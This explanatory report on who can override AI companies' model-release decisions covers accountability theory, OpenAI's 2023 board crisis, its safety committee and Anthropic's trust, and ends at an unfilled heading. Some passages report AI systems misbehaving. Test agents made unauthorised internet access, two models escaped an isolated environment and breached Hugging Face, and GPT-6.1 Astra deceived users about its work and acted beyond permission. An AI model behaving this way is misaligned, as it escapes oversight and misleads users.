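# Who can override an AI company's decision to release a model, and who holds that authority to account

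## What an override of a deployment decision is, and what makes it accountable

A deployment decision is a decision to release an AI model, widen or narrow access to it, withdraw it, or allow a particular use of it. The company that built the model normally makes this decision. Override authority is the power to reverse the company's decision, either by stopping a release or by compelling access or use. It amounts to final authority when no other body can undo the override in time to change the outcome. The subject matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because their skill at finding software flaws helps both people who defend computer networks and people who attack them.

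In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to delay the release of its frontier model GPT-5.6. OpenAI did so under protest, according to Perez (2026) in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how legal systems halt dangerous technology. The request rested on voluntary agreements, so OpenAI formally still had the authority to release the model and chose to wait.

With slightly different facts, someone else would have had the final say. A company's executives normally approve a release, but its board can dismiss them, and in some companies a trust chooses some of the board's members. A large customer can make its business conditional on terms the company dislikes. A minister may be able to forbid a release on national-security grounds, and a regulator may be able to do so under a statute written for the purpose. A court can suspend the release or the minister's order against it. A legislature can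 change the law that governs them all, but seldom within the few days available to settle a dispute over a release.

There is also a case for dividing final authority by type of decision. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts strong developer-side controls over whether to release a dangerous capability at all, but would leave decisions about particular high-impact actions to the hospital, bank or agency using the model, because that organisation bears the consequences. Wang calls the opposite arrangement "authority without consequence" and means it as a warning about AI developers, but the phrase applies equally to a minister or a trustee.

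### Stopping, compelling and switching off

A power to stop is narrower than a power to command. The tribunes of ancient Rome, for example, could forbid an act of government but could not run anything themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a list of fifty older devices for saying no. A company under a stop order loses time and revenue, while one under an order to supply has to lend its staff and servers to a use it has judged wrong, and perhaps remove safeguards first. Holding one of these powers does not confer the other. A government can use an export ban to keep a model away from foreigners, but not to make the developer sell the model to an army.

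Both powers differ from the technical ability to turn a model off. When the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, Anthropic had the technical means to end access. Perez describes the dispute as being over who should hold the authority, what evidence justified using it, and whose judgement of the models' safety should prevail.

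Perez also tried to measure how often each element is missing. Two language models from different laboratories coded about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 per cent of the 1,213 he retained, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop was conceivable but absent, the missing element depended on the type of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, someone usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to do so. With vehicles, robots and autonomous software, there was mostly no technical means of intervening. The pattern is more reliable than the percentages, because coding by language model is imprecise and the database includes only harms that somebody noticed.

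Yona, in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, reports that US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require certain developers to maintain a shutdown mechanism. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Without that power, only the developer could decide to use the mechanism. According to Perez's survey, as of early October 2026 no US legal instrument written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

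### What it takes to be accountable

Mark Bovens proposed a narrow definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) because people use the word for almost anything they like in an institution. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist, and it need not be the body that gave the actor its power.

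Scholars disagreed about the last element, the possibility of consequences, and some thought that reporting and debate were enough. Bovens sided with those who require it, because it distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences need not follow, and they need not come from the forum itself. An audit office, for example, can expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

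This definition excludes many things that AI companies and governments might offer as accountability. A developer that publishes a safety report with each new model is transparent, but it is accountable for the report only if a specific body can question it and act on the answers. Consulting outside experts before a release is participation rather than accountability. Control can also exist without accountability, which Bovens treats as only one form of control. A minister who orders a model withdrawn controls the company, but the order does not oblige the minister to explain anything to anyone.

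He adds a practical difficulty, the "problem of many hands". So many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what, and staff leave before the results are known. A model release seems likely to have this problem, since separate teams handle training, testing, security and sales.

Bovens allows that a forum's veto can count among the consequences an actor faces, so the power to block a release could itself be a form of accountability. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, instead class a veto as part of checks and balances, because it requires a second party's agreement before the act, and reserve accountability for what happens afterwards. In the US Constitution, for example, the president's veto is a check and impeachment is an accountability mechanism. Their distinction is more useful for deployment decisions because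 it separates a regulator's power to check a company by blocking a release from the easily overlooked question of whether the regulator answers for having blocked it, or for having let the previous model through.

### Accountable to whom

The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane were writing about bodies such as the World Bank. Critics called these bodies unaccountable, while their officials felt constantly supervised, because the two sides had different relationships in mind. On the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power. On the participation model, they answer to those affected by their decisions. The Bank answered to the governments that created and funded it, and a senior official who badly antagonised the US government could lose his job. It did not answer in the same way to poor people living with the results of its loans.

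Within a democracy, an election serves both models of accountability, because the voters who confer power are roughly the people who live under it. Across borders, they are no longer the same people. Suppose an American company offers a frontier model worldwide and an American minister wants it withdrawn. The minister answers to the president, who answers to American voters. The company's executives answer to a board, which answers to shareholders or trustees. Neither side answers to a clinic in Nairobi that relies on the model in its daily work. Grant and Keohane warn that domestic democracy can make this worse, because a government may serve its own citizens at the expense of people abroad. The Commerce Department's June order applied, by its terms, to foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American national elections.

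Giving everyone affected a say is difficult because there is no world public with settled membership and institutions through which to act, so nobody can say who should take part or how. Grant and Keohane point out that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a part in OPEC's deliberations.

Foreign users' remaining options are mostly informal. They can stop paying, and they can complain. Grant and Keohane count market pressure and reputation among seven mechanisms of accountability, and judge that these constrain companies with well-known consumer brands more than anonymous ones. They expect such pressure to affect powerful states less than the need to bargain with other states does. In a workshop memo, Keohane (2006) answered a colleague who wanted to reserve the word "accountability" for settings where account-holders have specific entitlements, which would exclude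 markets, peers and reputation. Keohane sympathised with the wish for precision but questioned such a sharp distinction. Under Bovens's definition, the colleague is right about customers, who can reduce a company's revenue by leaving but cannot oblige it to explain itself.

### Control in time

Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can get all the copies back, so holding someone to account afterwards does little good. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore start from control, which they define as the working capacity of identifiable people and bodies to notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, and block, halt or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those people and bodies must also answer for failing to use that capacity when they should have. Three of the paper's four authors work on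 tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, an interest the paper discloses.

Any one part of the definition can be missing. Outside evaluators may detect problems and warn about them without being able to stop anything. Detection can also come too late. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised communication and internet access by AI agents under test in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. A body with all the necessary powers may also fail to use them. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concern for years, but it never used the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

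The definition includes a penalty for failing to stop a deployment, but none for stopping one wrongly. Under the definition alone, an official who blocked every deployment would face no penalty. The paper addresses wrongful stops later, in the rules it proposes for a supervisor.

### Two errors

Perez illustrates the two errors with an escalator's stop button. The first error is failing to press it in an emergency. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed a marked stop button and nobody pressed it. He died ten days later. The second error is pressing the button needlessly, which can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once kept its buttons inconspicuous for fear of pranksters, which made riders less likely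 to press them in an emergency. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled.

The same trade-off applies to a model release. Let *p* be the probability that releasing the model causes serious harm, *L* the loss if it does, and *W* the loss from wrongfully stopping a model that would have been harmless. To minimize expected loss, the holder of the override power should stop the release when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *L*). If the harm would be nine times as bad as a wrongful stop, the threshold is one in ten. Of the models at that threshold, nine in ten would have done no harm. Even a careful holder of the power will therefore make wrongful stops, possibly many, so a single one does not prove bad faith.

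In practice, people with override authority also weigh their own losses. An official whose career would end after a missed danger, but who faces no penalty for a needless stop, has reason to block almost any release. An executive who would lose the market to a competitor by waiting has the opposite incentive. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

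Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, since it pushes *p* towards zero or one, and so can practice. After McCluskey's death, the Boston authority campaigned to get riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. But a mechanism added to prevent one error can itself be a new hazard, an objection raised in the title of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026).

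### Who checks the checker

Letting one body quickly overrule another gives it final authority, along with the risk that it will use that authority arbitrarily. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede as much about their own proposals: "There is no last checker, only the next one." Suppose a regulator can stop any release, and the legislature guards against arbitrary stops by letting a court lift them within a day. The court now decides which disputed models reach the public. If the legislature then lets itself overrule the court just as quickly, the legislature has the final say, and the worry about arbitrary decisions applies to it instead.

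Under Grant and Keohane's distinction between checks and accountability, a body can judge a decision afterwards without having the power to block it beforehand. Congress, for example, can impeach a president without holding the president's veto power. This separation is only partial, because an override holder who fears dismissal may decide as the dismissing body wishes, which would give that body control over the decision.

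The law can also limit the power to override, instead of relying on finding someone who can safely hold all of it. Perez gives two American examples. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days when a lawsuit is impracticable. Requiring a court order risks delay, while letting the regulator act alone means a mistaken order may stand for two months. That can be long enough to determine a frontier model's commercial prospects, however a court later rules.

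Any particular arrangement for overriding a deployment decision can be examined with five questions:

1. Who holds the power? The answer should identify a person or body, and say whether it can stop a release, compel one, or both.
2. What triggers it? Authority can be clearer than its trigger. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority for the June order against Anthropic plausible and the facts murky.
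3. What reasons must the holder give, and to whom? A public statement counts for less than an explanation owed to a body that can ask a second question.
4. Who can reverse the decision in time? An appeal that succeeds after the model has spread, or after its users have gone elsewhere, leaves final authority where it was.
5. Who can remove the holder, and does that body answer to anyone whom the decision affects?

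## The OpenAI board, from the 2023 dismissal to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job four days later. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained new terms from OpenAI confirming that a committee of directors can halt the release of a model. OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but the press reports of that decision do not mention the committee.

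### A business under a nonprofit board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for software that can do anything a human can, benefits all of humanity. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to build and sell products, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. By 2024, OpenAI was a large, fast-growing business under a board still bound to the original mission, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*.

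In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can replace them, but investors in OpenAI's subsidiary had no such power over the nonprofit's directors, who owed their duty to its mission. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

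The directors' strongest power over the business was their ability to choose and dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, told a court in 2026 that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important responsibility of a nonprofit board. He said the board may properly dismiss the chief executive if it decides he is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reports. Directors who objected to a release could therefore threaten to dismiss the chief executive who had approved it, but this worked only while people believed the threat.

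### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November the directors removed Altman as chief executive and took both him and the board's chair, Greg Brockman, off the board. Fortune (2024) reported that Brockman had not known about the plan. He quit as OpenAI's president. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly became chief executive.

The directors said publicly that they had lost confidence in Altman's ability to lead OpenAI, and that a review had found that he lacked candour with the board. They gave no examples.

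Nearly all of OpenAI's 800 or so employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, so employees threatening to quit had an obvious place to go.

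On 21 November the board decided to rehire both men. Most of the directors who had dismissed Altman then left the board, but Adam D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director.

Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. In March 2024 the new board released a summary but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024). OpenAI published the summary when it announced that Altman was rejoining the board. In it, WilmerHale attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

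WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. It also found that they had acted in haste, with no warning to key stakeholders, no full inquiry and no chance for Altman to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. According to the summary, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

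Despite the finding that Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to dismiss him, the board may still have been entitled to do so, and WilmerHale had accepted that the decision fell within the board's discretion. The investigation also had a structural weakness, because the two directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Outsiders also cannot compare the summary with the full report.

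More of the old board's case came out under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, testified that the board dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving honesty and candour rather than a single act. According to Lopatto (2026), she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She took this as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

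Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, said he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

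OpenAI responded that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor to his own AI company, xAI. That is a reason to be cautious about how his lawyers selected and framed the evidence. But Toner, Sutskever and Murati were OpenAI insiders, and Toner had already given part of the same account on a podcast in 2024.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

The board could remove Altman, but it could not make employees work for his successor. Most employees had a financial stake in the outcome. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) explains that OpenAI had reached a valuation of $90 billion less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and that employees' equity would be worth millions of dollars on the commercial path Altman represented. In Platformer's view, most of them also preferred to work at a conventional startup, so money may not have been their only motive.

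The finances of two former employees who later broke with OpenAI give some idea of the sums involved. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, held vested equity worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. He told the New York Times, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that he had been prepared to forfeit all of it rather than sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Todor Markov told Fortune (2025) that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. Both men acted against their own financial interest, but a board cannot count on hundreds of people doing the same within a weekend.

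Microsoft had no vote on the dismissal, but its position made the staff's threat to leave more credible. OpenAI was developing its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, as Microsoft (2023) had told the British government weeks earlier. Few other employers could have offered OpenAI's researchers both jobs and computing power on the scale they were used to. If the staff had moved, the nonprofit would have kept legal control of a company with hardly anyone left to run it.

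The board also asked everyone to trust its judgement without giving a documented example of Altman misleading the directors. One such example might have divided the staff, particularly since Murati and Sutskever had doubts of their own. Instead, employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a general charge of poor candour. The directors may have had legal reasons to say so little, but the public case for the dismissal was weakest in the only week when it could have affected the outcome.

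The directors also hadn't prepared any support outside the boardroom. WilmerHale's finding about key stakeholders suggests that neither Microsoft nor the staff had advance notice. There was a case for secrecy, because a warning would have given Altman time to organise. But it left four directors to face the company's staff and its largest backer alone, and Platformer describes one of them, Sutskever, as having backed the dismissal only initially.

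The board therefore had authority over the chief executive, but not final authority. The staff and Microsoft forced it to reverse the dismissal, although they had no formal power to do so. They owed nobody an explanation, beyond what Microsoft owed its own shareholders.

### Whether the reversal was right

On a rival reading, the structure did not fail. A handful of directors dismissed a successful chief executive without hearing him, gave no usable reasons and nearly destroyed the organisation they oversaw. The people who knew him best objected, and the board gave way. If an unaccountable override is as dangerous as having none, the revolt was a rough but welcome check on the directors.

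WilmerHale's findings about the procedure support much of this. By its account, the directors were not reacting to a dangerous product, so no emergency forced them to act. The board's defenders therefore have to explain why it held no inquiry or hearing.

The weakness of this reading is that the reversal did not depend on the merits of the board's case. Employees signed their letter before they had heard the board's evidence, and the investigation began more than two weeks after Altman's return. A board that had held a hearing and proved its case could have faced the same pressure, and the equity and the supercomputers would have mattered just as much. A better procedure might have kept some of the staff on the board's side, but no one knows whether it would have kept enough of them.

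Candour and safety are also harder to separate than WilmerHale's summary suggests, because directors who do not test models themselves depend on executives for information about them. In a video deposition for the Musk trial, Murati said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the company's safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). If she is right, the breakdown of trust concerned the information anyone would need to decide whether to veto a release.

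The board probably had serious grounds for the 2023 dismissal, handled them badly, and then lost for reasons that had little to do with those grounds or how it handled them.

### The Deployment Safety Board

The safety board in Murati's testimony was the joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI, not OpenAI's board of directors. The two companies set up its process in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to go through a review before its first release or before Microsoft put it into a product. The board reviewed a file that teams prepared on how they had measured and reduced the risks, including the results of adversarial testing. Microsoft told the British government that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process, and that it ran its own safety review afterwards.

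Kokotajlo gave a less flattering account in June 2024. He said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft began testing a version of its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said the board learned of the tests through reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

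A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this at the time. He said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. The mention of a predecessor seems inconsistent with Microsoft's own statement that the joint process dated from 2021. Platformer noted that the claim about the Indian tests was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, and that he was relaying what others had told him.

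Semafor found posts on a Microsoft forum in which testers in India complained about the chatbot months before its public launch. It had called one user "irrelevant and doomed", and another wrote that the bot should be removed or fixed completely. The posts confirm that a test took place and went badly, but they don't show which model was tested. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosemary Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the Musk trial in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. Her testimony contradicts Shaw's denial and makes the bypass seem more likely than it did in 2024.

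Campbell did not think the model had posed a huge risk. She worried about the precedent, since a company that skips a review when the stakes are low may not reliably hold one when they are high. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. This appears to be the episode in Murati's deposition. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming the lawyer's facts were true and had no view on whether they were.

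If both accounts are accurate, Microsoft and OpenAI each bypassed their joint safety board once, Microsoft in India and OpenAI with GPT-4 Turbo. The companies had created the board by agreement and could also agree to disregard it. Its members could refuse approval, but no outside body would have learned if a product had gone ahead without it.

### From a plan to a committee

Shortly after Altman's return, when most of the directors who had dismissed him had left, OpenAI published a safety plan that covered releases. An advisory group would review safety reports and send them to the executives and the board. The executives would decide whether to release a model, and the board could reverse their decisions, according to ThePrint. This gave the directors an explicit power to overrule release decisions without threatening the chief executive's job.

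OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee in spring 2024, and in a September resolution the nonprofit's board assigned it to oversee how the whole group develops and deploys models. Around the same time, the company was planning to free the business from the nonprofit altogether.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI at first wanted the nonprofit to stop overseeing its for-profit activities. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, opened a review of that plan on 9 October 2024, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, ran his own. OpenAI dropped the plan under pressure from both officials. In October 2025 it instead completed a recapitalisation that made the business a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

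Both officials agreed not to oppose the deal in return for commitments. The most detailed public text is a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). Under it, the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, as long as it holds a special class of shares. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up those shares. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

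The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. An executive therefore cannot override the committee by showing that a model passed its tests. The company and the foundation also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. The memorandum does not give the committee the power to order a release.

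Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The chair must sit on the foundation's board and not on the company's. The chair can still attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the same information as its directors. This addresses Toner's complaint about a poorly informed board, to the extent that the company's directors are well informed themselves.

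California also obtained some means of watching over the arrangement:

- The foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a reduction of its own right to appoint directors.
- It must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.
- Senior company officials must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's mission committee twice a year.
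- Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

Under these terms, unlike in the 2023 structure, a public official meets OpenAI regularly and can question it and take it to court. The attorneys general of Delaware and California are elected, so they answer to voters, but only those in their own states. In Bovens's terms, each is a forum, and OpenAI may face consequences. They are better placed to protect the structure than to intervene in a particular release, because a lawsuit would usually take longer than the release. Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's published list of commitments requires OpenAI to report when the committee halts a model, or when it considers halting one and decides not to.

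Critics of the restructuring disagreed about how much the concessions mattered. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, from the campaign group Not for Private Gain (2025), counts 20 of them. The group considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal, singling out the power to halt a release, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal complicates his claim, because the nonprofit's board did try to impose its will then, although the attempt lasted four days.

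Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, found a more specific weakness. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reports that the two boards had the same members at the time of the deal, except for Kolter. Directors who had approved a release as members of the company's board would have had to dismiss themselves for it as members of the foundation's. Anthropic, by contrast, gave a separate trust a say over its directors. OpenAI promised that within a year of the recapitalisation, by the end of October 2026, at least one more foundation director besides Kolter would have no seat on the company's board. Even then, two independent directors could not remove anyone unless others joined them.

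The recapitalisation did not remove the pressures that defeated the old board. By 2026 OpenAI's valuation had risen to $852 billion, more than nine times what it was at the time of the dismissal, so employees probably have more to lose now. A committee that holds back one model threatens them less than a board that dismisses the chief executive, so it may meet less resistance. But if executives ignored the committee, the foundation's last resort would be to replace the company's directors, which could set off a revolt like the one in 2023.

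### Musk's lawsuit

A court could also have changed who controlled OpenAI. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. He asked for tens of billions of dollars, the reversal of the 2025 recapitalisation and the removal of Altman and Brockman. If he had won everything he asked for, a federal judge would have removed Altman, which the old board had tried and failed to do in 2023.

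Altman testified that Musk himself had pushed early on for a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, his car company, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

After a three-week trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The recapitalisation therefore stood, and Altman and Brockman kept their positions.

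The decision settles little about who may stop a release. Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The suit did not concern the Safety and Security Committee's power, and the verdict does not establish that the old board was wrong to dismiss Altman or that Murati's and Campbell's accounts were untrue.

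### The pause in training and GPT-6.1 Astra

In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models being tested broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Further disclosures followed, and in late September news outlets reported that OpenAI had temporarily halted training of some of its most advanced models. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* attributes the halt to the company without naming the person or body that ordered it.

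The committee's authority to order such a halt is less clear than its authority to halt a release. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development and lets it require measures to reduce risk, which could plausibly include stopping a training run. But releases are the only thing it explicitly lets the committee halt.

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and accurately reporting its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between staying within limits and persisting when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at persisting.

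Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on the Wall Street Journal's original story, states that in tests GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so might have been unsafe. It was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, which makes its disregard for limits more worrying.

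This is a fuller explanation than the old board gave for dismissing Altman. It identifies two specific failures and the model OpenAI used as a comparison for one of them, although neither news report includes scores. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, and Jain was answering journalists, who cannot make the company say more.

CBS News, Israel National News and Reporter.gr all attribute the decision to OpenAI as a company without saying who made it, and none mentions the Safety and Security Committee, Kolter or the foundation's board. Jain's part in the announcement suggests that management reached the decision through its own review, in which case the committee had nothing to override. The committee may also have asked for the delay, or indicated that it would not approve the model. The published facts fit all of these explanations. The committee's absence from the reports is only weak evidence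 that it played no part, because OpenAI has no duty to disclose the committee's role.

OpenAI also gave up relatively little by stopping this model. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, the company had added two more models to the same family the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon. OpenAI did lose a launch around the time of its annual developers' conference, which opened the next day. The committee would face a harder test if executives wanted to release a model that had passed the company's own thresholds and that the business needed. No such case is publicly known. The delay of GPT-5.6 in June does not count, because the government had asked for it.

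California's attorney general could ask senior OpenAI officials whether Kolter's committee discussed GPT-6.1 Astra and what it decided, because they must make themselves available to his office every quarter. However, the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the answer.

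## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its safety policy

OpenAI had two overlapping boards, whereas Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company, who elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The trustees do not run the company, and they do not ordinarily approve its models for release.

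### How the trust works

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, the form OpenAI's business later took, so its directors may weigh the public good against stockholders' returns when they decide whether to deploy a model. Anthropic argues in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this permission is not enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, which gives directors little reason to put anyone else first.

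Anthropic therefore created a stockholder with no financial stake in its profits. In 2023 it issued a special class of stock, Class T, to the trust. The stock carries no right to dividends or sale proceeds, and its main use is to elect and remove certain directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the number of these directors rises gradually. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, the trust elected one of five directors at the end of 2023, and Anthropic had promised it a majority within four years.

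By October 2026 the board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), works out who had elected each director. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust was entitled to fill the other four seats. It had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to three of them, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

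That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust had a majority of the seats in early October, but it lacked a majority of the votes only because it had not yet chosen a replacement for Kreps.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and the heads of three nonprofits: Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah. Shah still chairs the trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, a national-security expert, it said trustees make these choices "in consultation with Anthropic".

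Christiano left for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Matheny left over a possible conflict of interest. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* describes them as the trust's two AI safety experts. At the end of May 2024 the trust had replaced neither, and the post's author had only just learned that Matheny had left months earlier. Besides Fontaine, the trust later added Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background Anthropic describes as law, governance and international affairs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The difference matters if trustees ever have to judge a technical argument about whether a model is safe.

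### From an objection to a veto

Anthropic must notify the trust in advance of certain actions that could significantly change the company. The examples given are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares, and they do not include an ordinary product launch. The notice presumably gives trustees time to act through their directors.

An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, the president or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the 2026 prospectus.

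If the trustees object to a planned release, they can advise management and the board against it and press the directors they elected. If those directors disagree, the trustees can try to replace them, and a new majority could then order the chief executive to wait, or dismiss him. This could take weeks, and the model might be on sale before the new directors met.

Anthropic wants trustees to stay out of day-to-day decisions and attend to long-range questions, such as whether executives have good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before rushing to release them. On that view, the trust influences releases mainly by choosing directors who will care about these questions.

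Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the company wanted stability. She thought something like Altman's dismissal could happen at Anthropic.

### The power to change the trust

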